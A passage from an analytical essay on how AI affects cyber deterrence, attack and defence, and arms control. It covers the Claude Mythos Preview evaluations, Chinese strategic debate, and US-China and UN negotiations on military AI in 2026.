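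The cases are less discouraging about attribution. Investigators linked the espionage campaign to Russia through the operator's language, methods and targets, and because the campaign matched public reports on a known group. Shen and Jiang had argued in 2018 that investigators could combine such clues with the political context. But AI weakens some of the clues they listed, such as an attacker's working hours, which can reveal a time zone. The Chinese-speaking operators had Claude searching for flaws around the clock.

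The attackers did much of their work on Anthropic's own service, which gave the company an advantage that Shen and Jiang could not have foreseen. An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves a record with a company that may pass it to the authorities, while one who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such record. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep strong offensive tools out of malicious hands. If so, AI companies may not be able to keep helping to attribute attacks as they do now.

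### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The debate that Uren calls moot began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before others exploited them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, treats the model as a national security risk that requires urgent action.

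*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

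The effect on deterrence depends on which skill improved. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI separated finding flaws from exploiting them. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, it put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In the heavily checked software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

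The clearest benefit for defenders was that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and rated the severity of flaws more accurately, so staff could spend less time checking reports. These improvements lower an attacker's chance of success, *p* in the worked example, but only where owners install the repairs. Better exploitation of flaws lowers the preparation cost, *K*, for any attacker with access to such a model. Neither finding provides much evidence about *q*, the chance of identifying the attacker, and only one of Epoch AI's tests was explicitly about defence. The results are therefore better evidence of what attackers could do than of whether attackers or defenders would prevail.

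The immediate fears did not come true. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a more measured reaction among security specialists a month after the announcement. Restricted access may partly explain this, so a quiet month is weak evidence of what would happen if such abilities were common. Epoch AI thinks defenders would then have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. The intruders in Anthropic's September cases had needed only ordinary Claude models, not Mythos.

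### The Chinese debate on attack and defence

Li Xiang, who wrote the chapter before Liu's in the SIPRI volume, is more hopeful that AI will favour defence. Li argues that complex attacks depend on planning in several dimensions, where human judgement matters most, while defence depends on detecting threats, processing data and reacting quickly, which machines do better. Li also expects AI to expose attackers by learning from large records of past attacks, which would strengthen both denial and retaliation.

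The 2025 campaign counts against this argument's sharp division of labour. People still chose the targets, as Li would expect, but AI carried out most of the attack. Glasswing also supports Li, since defenders can search their own software with a strong model before attackers get one. That head start depends on both restricting access to the model and repairing flaws quickly. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars have debated for decades whether cyberspace favours attack and lean towards thinking it does.

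Shen and Jiang think the contest between states is roughly balanced, although they grant the attacker some advantage because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. An attack reveals the flaw it used, the victim repairs it, and the next attack becomes harder. Defenders can also set traps, keep spare systems and recover quickly. As evidence, Shen and Jiang point out that states have not fought the frequent cyberwars we would expect if attackers had a large advantage.

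AI challenges the step about repair, because an attacker that can cheaply find new flaws or rebuild its tools is set back less by losing the old ones. The Russian operation already had agents that rewrote its malicious software whenever security products recognised it. Anthropic believes this could let capable attackers outpace new detection methods, "at least in theory". Shen and Jiang also think terrorists are unlikely to launch large cyberattacks, partly because advanced tools cost too much for what they would achieve. Liu expects machine learning to reduce this kind of cost.

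Their case for combining retaliation with good defence is more convincing. They don't rely on threats alone, since an attacker may be reckless or stay below the threshold for retaliation. Sound defences limit the damage and preserve the means to strike back. Against small groups with little to lose, a state would have to rely mostly on defence.

Chinese engineers have mostly responded by urging China to catch up. In *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* ("Security threats of AI-enabled cyberattacks and strategies for responding"), Fang Binxing and colleagues (2021) recommended that China build "equivalent capabilities" and share security data. Five years later, Chen and colleagues cited Mythos Preview as a milestone and called for Chinese control over the main models, standards and tools.

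Li's strategic argument for parity is that stability is low when only one power has AI-based cyber capabilities, but if its rival gains them too, each can deter the other. This assumes that both sides can tell when the gap has closed. Shen and Jiang point out that states hide their cyber weapons to keep them effective, which leaves rivals unsure of each other's capabilities and makes threats of retaliation harder to believe.

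## Why arms control for AI stalls, and what Liu proposes

The secrecy that makes threats of retaliation hard to believe also hinders agreed limits, because a state can hardly offer to give up a weapon it won't admit to having. But Liu attributes the failure of arms control in this field more to rivalry than to secrecy. The 2017 article ends by arguing that distrust between great powers carries over into each new technology, and that an agreement about one technology can't remove it. The 2019 chapter adds that AI may deepen the divisions.

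### From a technical lead to distrust

Liu starts from anarchy in Waltz's sense, which gives each government reason to seek security through better technology than its rivals have. A rival can't be sure that the lead will be used only for defence, so it invests too. Both may end up less secure, even though each acted rationally. Liu suggests that distrust in cyberspace may be an extension of this rivalry, so trust-building confined to cyberspace may achieve less than hoped. Arms control for cyberspace, outer space and AI faces the same difficulty.

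The 2015 understanding between China and the United States on commercial cyber-espionage is a fair test of Liu's argument. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions in the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, during a trade war, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was accusing China of breaking its promise. This is much what Liu would expect, because relations between the two countries had worsened even though the subject of the agreement was the same.

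Each side has favoured rules for outer space that would mostly restrain the other. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. Washington objected that nobody could verify it and that it left out missiles fired at satellites from the ground. In 2022 the United States sponsored a UN resolution against destructive tests of such missiles, and China and Russia voted against it.

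AI follows a similar pattern, with American officials and Chinese scholars both supporting rules while seeking strength. In an interview reported by Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent welcomed an agreement with China on military AI, but also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability"), blame Washington for a possible arms race. They want China to improve its own AI combat capabilities while promoting a global framework to govern such weapons. Each side can describe its own build-up as a response to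 the other's.

### Whether distrust or the technology is to blame

Nishida Michiru, the Japanese disarmament official who wrote the last essay before Saalman's conclusion, puts more weight on the technology. Nishida lists four conditions that arms control generally needs to succeed:

- The agreement must bring a significant gain in strategic stability.
- The parties must be able to define the controlled item and tell it apart from everything they still allow.
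- They must be able to verify compliance.
- The item should have few civilian or other permitted uses.

Nuclear arms control began with missiles and launchers because inspectors could verify them more easily than warheads. Machine learning does badly on three of the four conditions. Hospitals and armies use the same methods, so it is hard to tell a permitted system from a prohibited one. A state could also replace the software before an inspection and restore the original afterwards. Nishida adds that the technology spreads quickly, so an agreement would have to include many more countries than the five recognised nuclear powers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes a similar objection, that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably not feasible because AI is a general-purpose technology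 from the civilian world.

Both explanations have some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply in 1972, yet they agreed to limit missiles and missile defences that each could largely monitor by satellite, so distrust does not rule out a treaty when the parties can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year covered a technology with many civilian uses and provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme after joining. That case supports Nishida's explanation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, supports Liu's. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 even though missiles had not become harder to count, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

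Liu's and Nishida's explanations both imply that arms control for AI will fail at present. Better relations between the great powers would make limits possible if Liu is right, but if Nishida is right, even governments on good terms would struggle to define what they were limiting and to check compliance.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy") that a Cold War frame for Chinese-American rivalry over AI oversimplifies the international setting and overlooks other actors. Liu's argument about arms control also has this weakness. It gives companies and smaller states little part, even though the same article gives both a share in running the network. The omission is serious for AI because a treaty between two governments would not by itself bind a developer in a third country who publishes a capable model for anyone to download.

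### How AI-based defence encourages alliances

In the 2019 chapter, Liu gives a further reason to expect wider divisions. Liu argues that whether a defensive system learns from known attacks (*supervised learning*) or looks for departures from normal activity (*unsupervised learning*), it needs extensive data and strong intelligence networks, which few states can assemble alone. A state that wants effective deterrence therefore has to share information, and it will share most readily with states it already trusts. Liu therefore expects cyber alliances to become closer and more common, antagonism between rival groups to grow, and global agreement on norms to become harder.

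The reasoning is stronger for supervised learning than for unsupervised learning. A country that records only the attacks on its own networks will miss techniques that an enemy has so far used elsewhere, and an ally's records can fill the gap. For unsupervised learning, the most useful data describe normal activity on the defender's own network. An ally's traffic may help little, because normal activity can differ from one ministry to another.

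Companies also collect much of the data. A security firm with customers in 50 countries can learn from attacks on all of them without any treaty, which weakens the incentive to form alliances. The incentive returns if governments block security software from a rival's companies, as the United States did in 2024 when it banned new sales of products from the Russian firm Kaspersky. Restrictions on AI models, such as those on Mythos Preview, could have the same effect.

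Liu's last step, that closer alliances weaken global norms, is the least certain. Two organised blocs can sometimes bargain more easily than 100 separate governments, and the main nuclear treaties of the Cold War came from talks between the leaders of two blocs. Allies may also disagree about the rules while they share intelligence.

### What a forum could change

In 2017, Liu proposed a single international forum to discuss the security effects of new technologies together. The 2019 chapter calls for more dialogue among AI researchers, strategists and policymakers before the technology outpaces countries' ability to reach a consensus. Liu is not known to have proposed a detailed treaty.

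Such a forum could fill a gap. The UN's Global Mechanism covers state conduct in cyberspace. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, cover lethal autonomous weapons. Other UN bodies handle outer space, and the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI exclude military matters. None of these fully covers an AI system that helps to attack a satellite's control network, though several cover part of it.

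A combined forum would also allow bargains across fields. A state behind in AI but ahead in anti-satellite weapons could offer restraint on those weapons in return for restraint on AI. But a quarrel over one technology could then hold up progress on all of them, particularly if the forum worked by consensus.

The harder objection is that, on Liu's own premises, anarchy produces the distrust, and a new forum would leave anarchy in place. Whether the forum could still help depends on what governments want most. Suppose two rivals each choose between racing for a technical lead and holding back. If each would race even if it were sure the other would hold back, because it values the lead itself, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance won't change their choices. If each would hold back as long as the other did, and races only for fear of falling behind, they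 are in a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in 1978 to explain when states can cooperate under anarchy.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, a lead over a restrained rival is worth 3, a race between the two is worth 2, and restraint while the rival races is worth 0. If the government believes that the rival will hold back with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 4*r* from restraint and 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) from racing. Restraint is better when *r* is above two-thirds, so talks that raised *r* from 0.5 to 0.7 would change the decision. If the lead is worth 5 instead, racing is better at every value of *r*. Liu's claim that states seek security through a technical lead is consistent with both cases,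 but the forum's prospects depend on which one is true.

The best reply on Liu's behalf is that talks can reduce uncertainty about the technology even where interests clash. Two rivals that both want the lead may still both lose if a faulty system fires on the wrong target or one of them mistakes a malfunction for an attack. They can discuss how such systems fail, and what a false alarm would look like to the other side, without trusting each other's intentions. The dialogue Liu wanted suits this purpose because it would include researchers, who know what a test of a system can and can't establish, and officials, who know which misunderstandings would be dangerous.

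Experience gives this reply some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. In October 2019, the month Liu's chapter appeared, Brookings and Tsinghua University began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Sisson and other members of both delegations have since published their proposals together in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, takes a similar view. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Geiss told an audience at Tsinghua a major global convention remains unlikely in the short term and called for pragmatic dialogue instead.

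Distrust can still keep governments from using a communication channel when they need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Nishida also doubts that a hotline would help much if autonomous weapons left leaders no time to talk.

### Pledges and inspections

Li Xiang proposes that countries promise, reciprocally or unilaterally, not to strike first in cyberspace and not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. Li expects such promises to lead towards a system of cyber arms control, and cites two precedents from 2015, an agreement in which China and Russia promised not to launch cyberattacks on each other and a Chinese-American pledge on critical infrastructure.

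The American precedent is weaker than Li implies. The White House fact sheet that Li cites records a promise not to steal commercial secrets. On infrastructure, the two governments only welcomed that year's UN experts' report, which contains a voluntary norm against damaging it. A promise not to attack also does not clearly forbid an intrusion that only prepares an attack, and the victim may be unable to tell such preparation from spying. In February 2024, for example, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of energy, water and transport organisations so that they could disrupt them in a crisis, which China denied.

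Even so, Li's pledge avoids the problem of definition that troubles Nishida. It restricts what states do, so nobody has to decide which software counts as a weapon. Serious damage to a power grid is also hard to hide. The pledge would support the limited deterrence that Liu thinks possible, because it sets out in advance which attacks would cross a line. The victim would still have to show who was responsible.

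Nishida prefers limits on behaviour for the same reason. Nishida's suggestions include having states share information about their policies, regularly visit each other's facilities, promise not to attack nuclear command systems with autonomous weapons, and adopt a principle of meaningful human control over nuclear forces that use AI. The software problem affects visits less than it affects inspections, because visits are meant to build familiarity over years rather than prove compliance on a given day. Nishida admits that this approach is slow and that autonomy in weapons is advancing quickly.

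### China's official position

Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarising AI and a joint Chinese-American response"), notes that the Chinese government set out its own position on military AI in a paper that its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted to a CCW conference on 13 December 2021. In it, China calls on all countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also calls for human control of weapon systems and for international rules with broad participation. In Liu's account, states rationally pursue advantage when there is no higher authority. The official paper does not explain how anyone would check that they were refraining from it.

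In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government discusses outer space, cyberspace and AI together as emerging fields and calls for the UN to be at the centre of rule-making. Liu had grouped the same three fields in 2017, but this isn't evidence that Liu influenced the white paper, since many writers on strategy group them this way.

China's definitions limit what its support for rules would mean in practice. In 2018 it told the CCW talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other features, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would require them to give up little. This problem underlies Nishida's condition that the parties must define the controlled item clearly, because a government can support a treaty and keep its weapons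 if the definition is narrow enough.

### Negotiations in late 2026

China and the United States have moved towards the kind of dialogue Liu recommended. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements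 did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also less precise, because "major" has no agreed meaning and approving a machine's list of targets in seconds could count as involvement. Neither side has explained how the commitment will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Nishida suggested a similar principle for nuclear forces in 2019 but could not say how anyone would verify it.

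The Shenzhen agreement is mixed evidence for Liu's argument. The two leaders found a common interest in human control despite their distrust, but they expressed it in a statement that requires little of them and that neither can check. Meanwhile, the contest over chips and models continued.

The UN talks in Geneva ended two days later with a similar compromise. The parties to the CCW agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, names Russia as the leading opponent and lists China among the states that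 supported a new protocol or were open to one. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea preferred a nonbinding agreement.

These positions don't follow the alliances that Liu expected to harden. Belgium disagreed with its larger NATO allies, New Zealand with its Five Eyes partners, and China with Russia. The split in Geneva suggests that a government's own weapons programme may shape its position as much as its alliances do. It doesn't refute Liu's argument about alliances, because he was writing about cyber norms, where shared intelligence matters more. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties will again be able to block a binding text in 2028.
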